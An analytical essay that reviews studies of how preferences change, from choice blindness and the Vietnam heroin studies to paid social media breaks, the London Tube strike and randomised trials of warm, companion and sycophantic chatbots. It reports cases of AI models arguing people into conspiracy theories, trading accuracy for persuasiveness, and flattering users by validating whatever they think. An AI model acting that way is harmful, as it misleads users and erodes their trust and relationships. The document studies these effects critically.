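Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers in conspiracy theories resist counterevidence partly because it is rarely compelling or tailored to their own reasons. They had 2,190 believers describe a theory and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which generated specific counterarguments. Belief fell by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. Costello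 and colleagues later posted a correction archive of the data, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20%. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the approach to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which have centuries of prejudice behind them.

Accurate arguments produced this durable change, but the experiment can't show that their accuracy made it last, because nobody heard inaccurate arguments for comparison.

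In a later study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Roughly 40% of the immediate persuasive effect remained a month after conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o.

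The difference between that 40% and the undiminished effect on conspiracy beliefs may be due to the topics, rather than to true information having a more lasting effect. Someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing the other side from newspapers and relatives, while someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may rarely hear them mentioned again.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, and instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version gave similar results. The size of an immediate change in belief is therefore weak evidence of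 whether the person has learned something true.

In the same experiment, a further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. So a change that rests on falsehoods may be easy to undo with accurate information, which makes stability under *accurate* new information a more promising test than stability in general. But this test would miss the car salesman who steers customers with carefully selected truths. And because the false claims were corrected, the experiment can't show whether false beliefs would have lasted as long as true ones if left alone.

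### Reasons for choices nobody made

People who have changed their minds can usually explain why, but a good explanation may not show that they weighed reasons. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people explain choices they never made almost as readily as choices they did make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. One man explained his supposed choice by saying that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

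This effect is called *choice blindness*. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again after the swap. The false feedback about their first choice made them more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected.

Political opinions can matter more to people than faces in a photograph. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their views on current political issues and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the issues again a week later, their views were still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to argue for the altered answer. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

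The experimenters know exactly how these preferences formed because they induced them. An induced attitude can last a week without further prompting, and the person who holds it will defend it. It could easily pass Donald Bruckner's test, which asks whether a person would endorse a preference after examining it. Taking the test might even strengthen the attitude, since people's attitudes shifted more when they argued for the false answer. Asking people to justify a preference in an interview may therefore help produce the stability that the interview is meant to detect.

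A signed questionnaire is normally good evidence of what someone thinks, and a person with no firm view on a road toll may reasonably take their own apparent answer as a guide. But these participants were shown altered answers. Researchers could therefore show people the original questionnaire and ask again. Those who return to their first answer were probably relying on the false record. Those who keep the new one may have found a reason they would have accepted anyway, or may have got used to the position. People noticed and objected to half the alterations, so the method works best on views that were loosely held to begin with, which is also where an observer would most expect drift.

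### Changes that never happened

In some experiments, a preference appears to change when it has not. The best-known case is the *free-choice* experiment, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to show that choosing something makes people like it more. Participants rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls.

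Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that people can rate an option higher after choosing it, and a rejected option lower, even if their preferences haven't changed. Ratings are noisy, and the choice reveals something about a person's liking that the first ratings missed.

For example, suppose everyone rates two prints at 5 out of 10. In fact, half of them like the first print at 6 and the second at 4, and the other half like them the other way round. When they choose, 80% pick the print they really like more. When they rate the prints again, the noise averages out and the ratings match their real liking. For the 80%, the chosen print has gone from 5 to 6 and the rejected one from 5 to 4, which opens a gap of 2 in favour of the choice. For the other 20%, the gap is 2 in the wrong direction. The average is

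0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

The experimenter would report that choosing had moved the prints' ratings 1.2 points apart, although nobody's liking for either print had changed.

A control group that rates the prints twice and chooses only afterwards can expose the problem, because the choice cannot have affected either rating. In the example, this group would still show a gap of 1.2. If people who chose between the two ratings showed a gap of 1.8, only the extra 0.6 could be an effect of choosing. Chen and Risen ran such a comparison and found that ratings spread apart in the control group too.

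Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies whose designs avoid this artefact and still found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than the original design suggests. Tali Sharot and colleagues found the effect in 2010 even when the choice could not have revealed an existing preference. They told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but the screen had shown only meaningless symbols. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destination they had supposedly chosen, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

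In a 2012 experiment with ordinary choices between destinations, Sharot and colleagues found that the change in preference was still there two and a half to three years later, after controlling for what people had liked beforehand. Participants had learned nothing about the places by choosing between their names, so the change was a form of drift. It lasted far longer than the policy views people formed in Dallas after a weekend of reading, discussion and questions to experts.

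## Field experiments that interrupt a behaviour

Researchers can also interrupt something people already do every day, by removing access to it or paying them to stop. They later restore access or end the payments and measure how much of the behaviour returns. If they choose at random whose behaviour to interrupt, the people who carry on as usual provide a comparison.

Interrupting a behaviour directly tests whether it persists after abstinence, but each result has more than one explanation. Suppose a woman who watches two hours of videos every evening gives them up for a month and afterwards watches only one hour. Her habit may have weakened, or she may have found out that she prefers reading. If she goes straight back to two hours, she may have missed the videos for good reasons, or she may be unable to stay away from them.

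Before the month begins, the researchers could ask her how much she expects to watch afterwards. She could foresee that a habit would weaken, but a discovery should surprise her. They could also ask what she would pay for a lock that cuts off the videos after an hour, since a contented viewer wouldn't want one. Following her for a year would help too, because a weakened habit tends to rebuild, while a discovery should last as long as she remembers it.

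### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

The most famous interruption of this kind happened without an experiment, when American soldiers came home from Vietnam, where heroin was common. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues followed them after their return. According to *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (2016), a review of this work, 34% of the soldiers used heroin in Vietnam and 20% had symptoms of dependence. In their first year back in the United States, 10% tried heroin but only 1% became addicted again.

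The review warns that second-hand accounts of these findings can be selective, and the 1% is easy to misread. It is a share of all the soldiers, most of whom had never used heroin. If everyone in that 1% had been dependent in Vietnam, only about one in twenty of the dependent men became addicted again within the year. But *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* cites another of Robins's figures, for 281 men who considered themselves addicted to narcotics in Vietnam. Only 39% of them said they had used no narcotics in the three years after coming home, so about six in ten presumably had. A researcher would conclude that most of these men relapsed if any use counted as relapse, but that few did if only addiction counted.

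Most veterans told Robins that heroin was easy to get at home, so a lack of supply doesn't explain their low rate of addiction. Becker and Murphy's explanation, the stress of fighting, is also weaker than it looks, since soldiers mostly used heroin behind the lines or on leave. But when the soldiers flew home, the price of heroin, the people around them and those people's attitudes to the drug all changed at once, and no similar group of users stayed behind for comparison.

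The veterans also never returned to the circumstances in which they had used heroin. They could get the drug again but, as Bernheim and Rangel suggest, met few of the cues they associated with it. Robins's work is therefore good evidence that many people who seem addicted can stop, but it can't show whether the veterans' habit faded, their craving lacked its cues, or they decided after reflection that heroin had no place in civilian life. It would have helped to ask the men before they left Vietnam whether they expected to use heroin at home, and later how they felt when they ran into someone they used to take it with.

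### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) had much more control over the interruption. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

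A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $50 for every hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, relative to the control group. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit, and they use a version of the habit stock to work out how quickly it fades. The fall from 56 to 19 implies that each minute cut in one three-week period lowers use in the next by about a third of a minute. By itself, the 19-minute cut should have reduced use by about 6 minutes in the following period. The actual reduction was 12 minutes, so the other 6 must have been left over from the paid weeks. Since 6 is about 30% of 19, about 30% of the stock survives each three-week period.

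This calculation doesn't test the habit explanation, because it uses the two follow-up figures to set the model's two unknowns. A mixture of habit and learning would fit those figures just as well. The table projects their estimates forward and compares them with an invented alternative, in which the paid weeks also taught people something that permanently lowers their use by an average of 10 minutes a day.

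| Three-week period | Measured cut (minutes a day) | Habit only | Habit plus a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in force | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| First after payments | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Second after payments | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Third after payments | not measured | 8 | 10 |
| Fourth after payments | not measured | 5 | 10 |
| A year after payments | not measured | 0 | 10 |

The recording stopped just before the two explanations would have started to diverge.

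Participants' predictions are better evidence of habit. Just before the payments began, Allcott and colleagues asked people how much they would use the apps in each coming period. Those about to be paid expected to use them less even after the money stopped, and they were roughly right about how much less. They can't have based this prediction on anything they later discovered by using the apps less. If they already believed they would be happier with less Facebook, they had a reason to cut down without the money. However, someone could also foresee learning a skill. A man might reasonably expect three weeks of reading on the train to get him back into reading, without knowing which books he would like.

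People seem to know about their habits without acting on that knowledge. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it started, and a person who fully took habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. The model predicts an early cut of about 16 minutes a day, but the actual cut was about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, when it should have been largest. This response is much weaker than Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction predicts, although smokers seem to look ahead when they know a tax is coming.

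Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that what looks like habit may also include what economists call investment. They list several exercise studies among those in which a temporary intervention had lasting effects, although such effects often fade. In experiments that pay people to go to the gym, someone who has gone for a month may keep going out of habit, or because they found that they like it, but they are also fitter, so the same workout hurts less. Fitness, like a habit stock, grows with use and fades without it, so another break would not separate fitness from habit. Measuring fitness would, and so would asking people whether they enjoyed the visits more than they had expected.

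### Limits people set for themselves

In a second treatment in the same experiment, a randomly chosen 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app on their phone. When time ran out, the app closed, and most people could get more time only after a delay, if at all. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but in the last three weeks of the experiment 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use. The group's use of the six kinds of app fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

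Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, and a fifth would give up more than $10. Other economists have warned that people may accept such offers to please the researcher or because they misunderstand them. That seems less likely here, because participants kept using the limits for weeks, and those who reported more symptoms of addiction tended to value the limits more.

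Paying for a limit is evidence of a self-control problem, but it doesn't show whether past use created the urge. The response to the bonus is some evidence that past use matters, but someone content with their use would also have cut down for $50.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use. The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and they model the limits as removing temptation completely. Lower use then weakens the habit, which lowers use further and roughly doubles the effect in the long run, to 48 of the 153 minutes a day.

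The doubling assumes that people's lower use after the bonus ended was due to habit. If they cut down only because they had learned something, the estimate would fall to 24 minutes, or about 16%. One reason to doubt the habit explanation is that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks if a habit was weakening, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The estimate could also be too low, because people could often get round the limits, which therefore probably did not remove all temptation. Most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried give a figure above 31%.

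In the 2026 policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute about one third of social media use to "digital addiction", a term that covers some fairly mild cases. They originally estimated that a charge of $1.09 an hour would reduce the average participant's use to the level they would have chosen in advance. Someone who would cut back for that amount is hard to describe as acting under a compulsion. But participants differ widely. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 26% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

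### Weeks without Facebook

An earlier experiment, published in 2020, removed access altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow, Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer had people deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. This reduced their Facebook use by about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. The later paper on phone use lists this experiment among those whose effects outlasted the intervention.

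Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report two large experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The control groups deactivated their accounts for only the first week, so the results measure the effect of five more weeks away. Those extra weeks improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook experiment and 0.041 in the Instagram experiment. An exploratory analysis suggests that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

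Measuring mood in this way could help distinguish learning from compulsion if people noticed the improvement. People who are happier without Facebook and stay away may have learned something, while going back despite being happier without it looks more like compulsion. But an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past only about two others. Moods vary far more than that from day to day, so most people whose mood improved by this much probably could not tell. Someone could return to Facebook in good faith, having concluded from six weeks away that it made no difference.

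Researchers should measure what a break does to people and also ask them what they think it did. If a woman says she slept better and worried less without Instagram, but then uses it as much as before, that is some evidence of compulsion. If she noticed no difference, her return is not strong evidence of anything. Even if she felt better without it, she might have a good reason to go back, for example because her friends arrange everything there.

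### A strike that taught commuters something

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Every station was open again on the 7th. Larcom, Rauch and Willems used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike (*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, working paper 2015, journal article 2017).

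Nearly 7,000 of the commuters had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. On the last day of the records, the share making a different journey from their old one was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed route during the strike than among those who had not. The difference between people whose usual stations closed and those whose stations stayed open was smaller, at 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues prefer the larger figure because their records don't include the stations where people changed trains, so the second comparison counts some disrupted commuters as undisrupted. But people partly chose whether to change route during the strike, so the larger figure may include some who were about to change anyway, such as those starting a new job.

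The commuters who switched seem to have learned something. The two-day strike gave them very little time to form a habit, and some went back and forth between the old route and the new one before settling. One commuter who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf started from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two stations afterwards, and then settled on Elverson Road. An observer who counted reversals would have thought this commuter's preference unstable while it was becoming better informed.

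The best evidence comes from the Underground map, which distorts distances more in some parts of London than in others. Larcom and colleagues reasoned that commuters in badly distorted areas had more to learn, so the strike should have changed their routes more. The results are generally consistent with this, though only seven of the twelve estimates are statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. The strike also seems to have had more effect on people who had been using slower lines. There is no obvious reason why a new habit would depend on the accuracy of a map or the speed of the old line.

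Researchers could apply the same idea to paid breaks from social media. If a break works by teaching people something, it should have a larger lasting effect on those who have never taken one. If it works by weakening a habit, the heaviest users should change most, whether or not they have taken a break before. The two groups will overlap, but a sample of 2,000 people should be large enough to compare heavy users who have taken a break before with heavy users who haven't.

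Commuters who had changed route during the strike cut their time on public transport by an average of about 1% more than the others did, or about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey. That average includes the large majority who went back to their old route. If the whole saving came from about 5% of commuters, each would have saved more than six minutes, which seems a lot. The records also leave out walking at either end, so some people may have swapped time on a train for time on foot.

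Before the strike, these commuters' behaviour was very stable, yet some of them did not know of a route they would prefer, just as the economist had refused celeriac for years without tasting it. Larcom and colleagues estimate that not trying the best unfamiliar route for a day would make sense only if the trial cost a commuter more than £380. They conclude that people experiment too little. The £380 figure depends on a rough valuation of commuting time, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the conclusion to fail.

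The records end after six working days, so it is unclear how long commuters kept to their new routes. Allcott and colleagues followed people for much longer after their bonus ended and found that its effect was fading. If most of the commuters who switched in February had returned to their old routes by the summer, the case for learning would be weaker, though some might have gone back only because the new route was unpleasant in hot weather.

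### Losing a chatbot

A similar interruption happens when a company withdraws an AI model that people use every day. Some users may ask for it back because they compared it with its replacement and found that the old model gave better answers, or because they had grown used to its manner and miss it. Their complaints would sound much the same in either case.

The Underground strike was informative because it affected some commuters more than others and because the old routes reopened. A company that withdraws a model from everyone has no comparison group, and if it never restores the model, it can't see how many people would have gone back. It would learn more by choosing a random half of its users, asking whether they expect to return to the model, withdrawing it from them for two months, and then letting them choose between it and its replacement.

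The company could also show users answers from both models without saying which was which. Someone who had learned that the old model was more accurate should still prefer its answers, at least on questions where they can judge accuracy. If they were attached only to its name, they should choose its answers no more often than chance. But a user who loved the old model's tone would probably recognise it, and this test could not show whether they loved it on its merits or because they had heard it every day for a year.

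## Randomised trials of repeated chatbot use

Researchers can also give people a chatbot to talk to every day, control how it behaves, and see whether what those people want changes. They then know how each participant came to use the chatbot, which they rarely know about an ordinary user.

### Warm and cold chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults. The researchers adjusted the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, to make its replies more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the user, while the least were formal and impersonal. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions and talked to it for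 5–10 minutes every weekday, either about their own life or about UK policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from people growing to like the cold versions, rather than from people tiring of the warm ones. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

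Attachment followed a different pattern. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Scores rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions. Users of the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on average. At the end of the trial, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better than that of users of the cold versions.

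Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking, which is how Holton and Berridge distinguish compulsion. But sadness at parting is a doubtful measure of wanting. Someone can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting another week of it. Most of the rise also came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the fourth it meant the end of the daily conversations. A person who had sensibly come to value the conversations would also be sadder on that last Friday.

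The only behavioural measure came at the end, when Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to the month-long or single-session study, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They did randomly assign chatbot versions within the month-long study, and users of the warm and cold versions said goodbye at similar rates overall.

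The lack of a health benefit is also weak evidence of compulsion, because people often want pleasant things that do nothing for their health. The warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, although this advantage shrank over the month.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking for the chatbot fell, which the researchers count as a sign of dependency.

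This classification uses only the direction of each trend, not its size. If nobody's feelings had changed and the ratings varied at random, about half of the liking trends and half of the sadness trends would point up, and about a quarter of people would land in each of the four possible groups. A better comparison uses the observed rates, with sadness rising for 68% of people and liking falling for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would still appear dependent.

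| Liking | Sadness at parting | Actual share | Share if the two trends were unrelated | Share if ratings only wobbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Fell | Fell | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Rose | Fell | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Fell | Rose | 23% | 28% | 25% |

The actual figure is below both benchmarks. Liking and sadness moved together more often than unrelated trends would, so for most people wanting and liking seem to have stayed connected. Some of the 23% may still have had a real problem, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

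The comparison between warm and cold chatbots is more informative, because random fluctuations should affect both groups about equally. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows the dependency pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. The rates are roughly 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the pattern in one person is very weak evidence of which kind of chatbot they used.

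Even this difference may have arisen without the warm chatbots making anyone want them more. The warm chatbots lost some of their novelty while people came to like the cold ones more, so liking probably fell for more of the warm chatbots' users. Suppose that sadness rose for 68% of people in both groups, regardless of whether their liking fell. If the share of people whose liking fell was just 6 percentage points higher in the warm group, that alone would make the share in the dependency category about 4 percentage points higher.

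Kirk and colleagues could have learned more by keeping the chatbot available after the payments stopped. The goodbye was participants' only chance to accept or decline an unpaid conversation. Someone who liked the chatbot less each week but still used it every evening for a month without pay would be a much more convincing case of dependency than someone who reported feeling sad on one day.

### After the trial ends

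Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, checked whether people kept using a chatbot after the trial ended. They paid 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of these respondents, 22% of the Replika group had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the word-game group had continued to play. Six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games.

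Three weeks of daily conversation therefore left most people with little desire for more. Six people are too few to show how often a strong attachment develops, and a trial this small could easily miss one if it is rare. Continued use alone is also weak evidence of compulsion, since few people would worry about the 26 who kept doing a daily puzzle.

People who already use AI by choice may be more attached to it. In the summer of 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned some to stop for two weeks and the rest for only one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had kept to the rules throughout.

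Two weeks after access returned, people who had taken the long break reported considerably lower AI use than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their usage records, the two groups' use of ChatGPT did not differ significantly. The records cover only about half the sample, so they may have missed a real difference. People may also have believed, or wanted the researchers to believe, that they had cut down more than they had.

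The long break also made people slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations during the two weeks and 0.16 two weeks later. They reported seeing more people, and some described asking friends or relatives for help they would normally have got from AI. These estimates are a little uncertain because 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

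If people felt better without AI, noticed it and went straight back, that might suggest compulsion. About 42% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, so even those who noticed an improvement had a good reason to go back. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who would have demanded more, the group in whom compulsion would be most likely.

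### Choosing between a person and an AI

Another set of experiments measured what people chose after trying a chatbot for emotional support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned the partner at random, regardless of the answer. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said whom they would want to talk to next time. Among those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger.

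Shi and colleagues describe this as AI use making people more willing to choose AI again. But their counts suggest that talking to a human stranger reduced the preference for AI more than talking to AI increased it. Of the 529 people who talked to the AI, 68% had wanted an AI beforehand, and that share rose by about 2 percentage points afterwards. Of the 415 who talked to a human, 62% had wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. These changes are only a rough guide to the effect of each conversation, because the before and after questions differed slightly in wording and no group went without a conversation.

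Shi and colleagues ran a much longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants chose whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option.

| Topic of the conversations | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Chose a human before | Chose a human after |
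|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The first column shows that the personal group was already 11 points keener on AI than the non-personal group before the conversations began. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one trial in a hundred. A more likely cause is who was left out of the analysis, which covers fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues excluded many of the others for missing daily tasks or using the chatbot too little. People who disliked discussing their feelings with a machine may have been more likely to give up if they had to do it every day, leaving more enthusiasts in the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found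 a clear effect, but enthusiasts may also be more likely to warm to AI over the month.

### Learning or exposure

If the shift is real, people may have learned that AI was better at emotional support than they expected, or they may have come to favour it simply because they had spent time with it.

Some of the evidence favours learning. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support about 1 point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Ratings of human listeners' emotional support did not rise, and people who had asked for a human got less support than they expected, although people found the human listeners much less judgemental than they had feared. The ratings therefore seem to reflect what happened in the conversation, rather than people simply liking a partner more after spending time with them. In the OpenAI trial, a month of non-personal conversations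 did not make people want to discuss personal issues with AI, though a general fondness for the chatbot might have.

Other results are harder to explain as learning. Only people who had asked for an AI rated it more highly than a human listener on every measure. An automated check found that the AI's replies were equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. People's enjoyment of the conversation therefore depended partly on their expectations, an effect missing from the simplest learning model, in which people only adjust their expectations to fit what they enjoyed.

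Shi and colleagues could test whether learning or exposure explains the changed preference by giving some people a chatbot that responds politely but listens badly. A month with that chatbot should reduce their preference for AI if they learn from their conversations, but increase it if exposure is what matters. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes close to this test. Users of the warm and cold chatbots had the same number of sessions, but the warm group became more interested in AI companionship, so the number of sessions can't explain the difference. But the warm chatbots weren't rated as more helpful, so people may have been responding to their warmth rather than learning that they gave better support.

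Asking everyone again a month after their last conversation would also help. Kirk and colleagues found that a single session with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. But the people who had a month of sessions answered on the final day, before any effect had time to fade, so comparing the two groups doesn't establish that the effect needs repetition, which would point to habit. Shi and colleagues also asked their questions straight after the five-minute conversations, and participants in the OpenAI trial answered at the end of the 28 days.

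### When one choice leads to the next

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that small shifts like these can build on one another through *path dependence*, in which earlier choices influence later ones. Many people first get emotional support from AI by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague along the way, and gets a sympathetic reply. It goes better than they expected, so they think of AI the next time they are upset. The AI is available at midnight, when their friends aren't, and each time they use it, going back to friends takes a little more effort. Chatbot companies also have an incentive to keep people talking.

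A series of informed choices can produce a result that looks more like drift, even if nobody is addicted or mistaken. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her worries whenever her sister is too busy to talk. She may be right every time that the chatbot is the better option that evening. But after a year, she and her sister may have lost the habit of confiding in each other, which she would never have agreed to at the start. An observer who asked her about any single evening would still hear a good reason for using the chatbot.

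The laboratory results give a rough idea of how far the process might go. Suppose that each conversation affects only the next choice, that people always get the partner they choose, and that the figures of 70.1% after an AI and 45.5% after a human stay the same. The share of people choosing AI would then settle where the number switching to it equals the number switching away:

long-run share = 0.455 ÷ (0.455 + 0.299) = 60%.

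This is slightly below the 65% who wanted an AI before their first conversation. This kind of path dependence strongly affects the next choice, but people can still choose differently afterwards.

The result changes if humans are often unavailable. Suppose that half the time someone wants to talk to a person, nobody is free and they use AI instead. The share who would choose AI then settles at about 66%, but AI ends up providing about 83% of the conversations. An observer who inferred preferences from use would think people preferred AI much more than they did. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* emphasises availability, and this example supports that emphasis, although here availability mostly changes what people do rather than what they want.

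The human partners in the laboratory were strangers, and people may respond differently to friends. The effects might accumulate, as the argument assumes, or fade between conversations. The OpenAI trial can't show which, because participants had to use the chatbot every day. To test for path dependence, researchers would need to give people a few weeks of AI support, then let them choose freely and track whether they turn to AI or to other people. If the gap between them and a comparison group kept widening after the assigned conversations stopped, that would be strong evidence for the argument.

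### Chatbots that agree with everything

In the OpenAI trial, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. People who already liked AI may have prompted more validation, so this correlation doesn't show that validation changed anyone's preference. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how much validation people received. In their three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, some people discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot, which supported whatever they thought. Others had a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot.

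People who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

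The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so anyone who watched only their behaviour would have missed the difference in how they valued their friends. That difference might later affect whom they turn to.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel nearly as well understood as their friends did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers did not vary the gap directly, so something else might have affected both it and people's satisfaction.

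Giving people a choice does not guarantee that the choice is informed, either. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They had only three short exchanges with each chatbot, so they could not find out how three weeks of use might affect their view of their friends, or whether the sycophantic chatbot's appeal would fade, as it did for Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots.

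In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just used a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. The researchers could have tested this expectation by arranging that conversation and asking afterwards how much effort it took. If it was as hard as people expected, the chatbot may have shown them a real shortcoming in their relationships. If it was easier, the chatbot had made them too pessimistic, and one good conversation might be enough to correct that. Conversation was easier than expected for people in Shi and colleagues' experiments, who found strangers less judgemental than they had feared.

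## Reversal rates in repeated choices and revised plans

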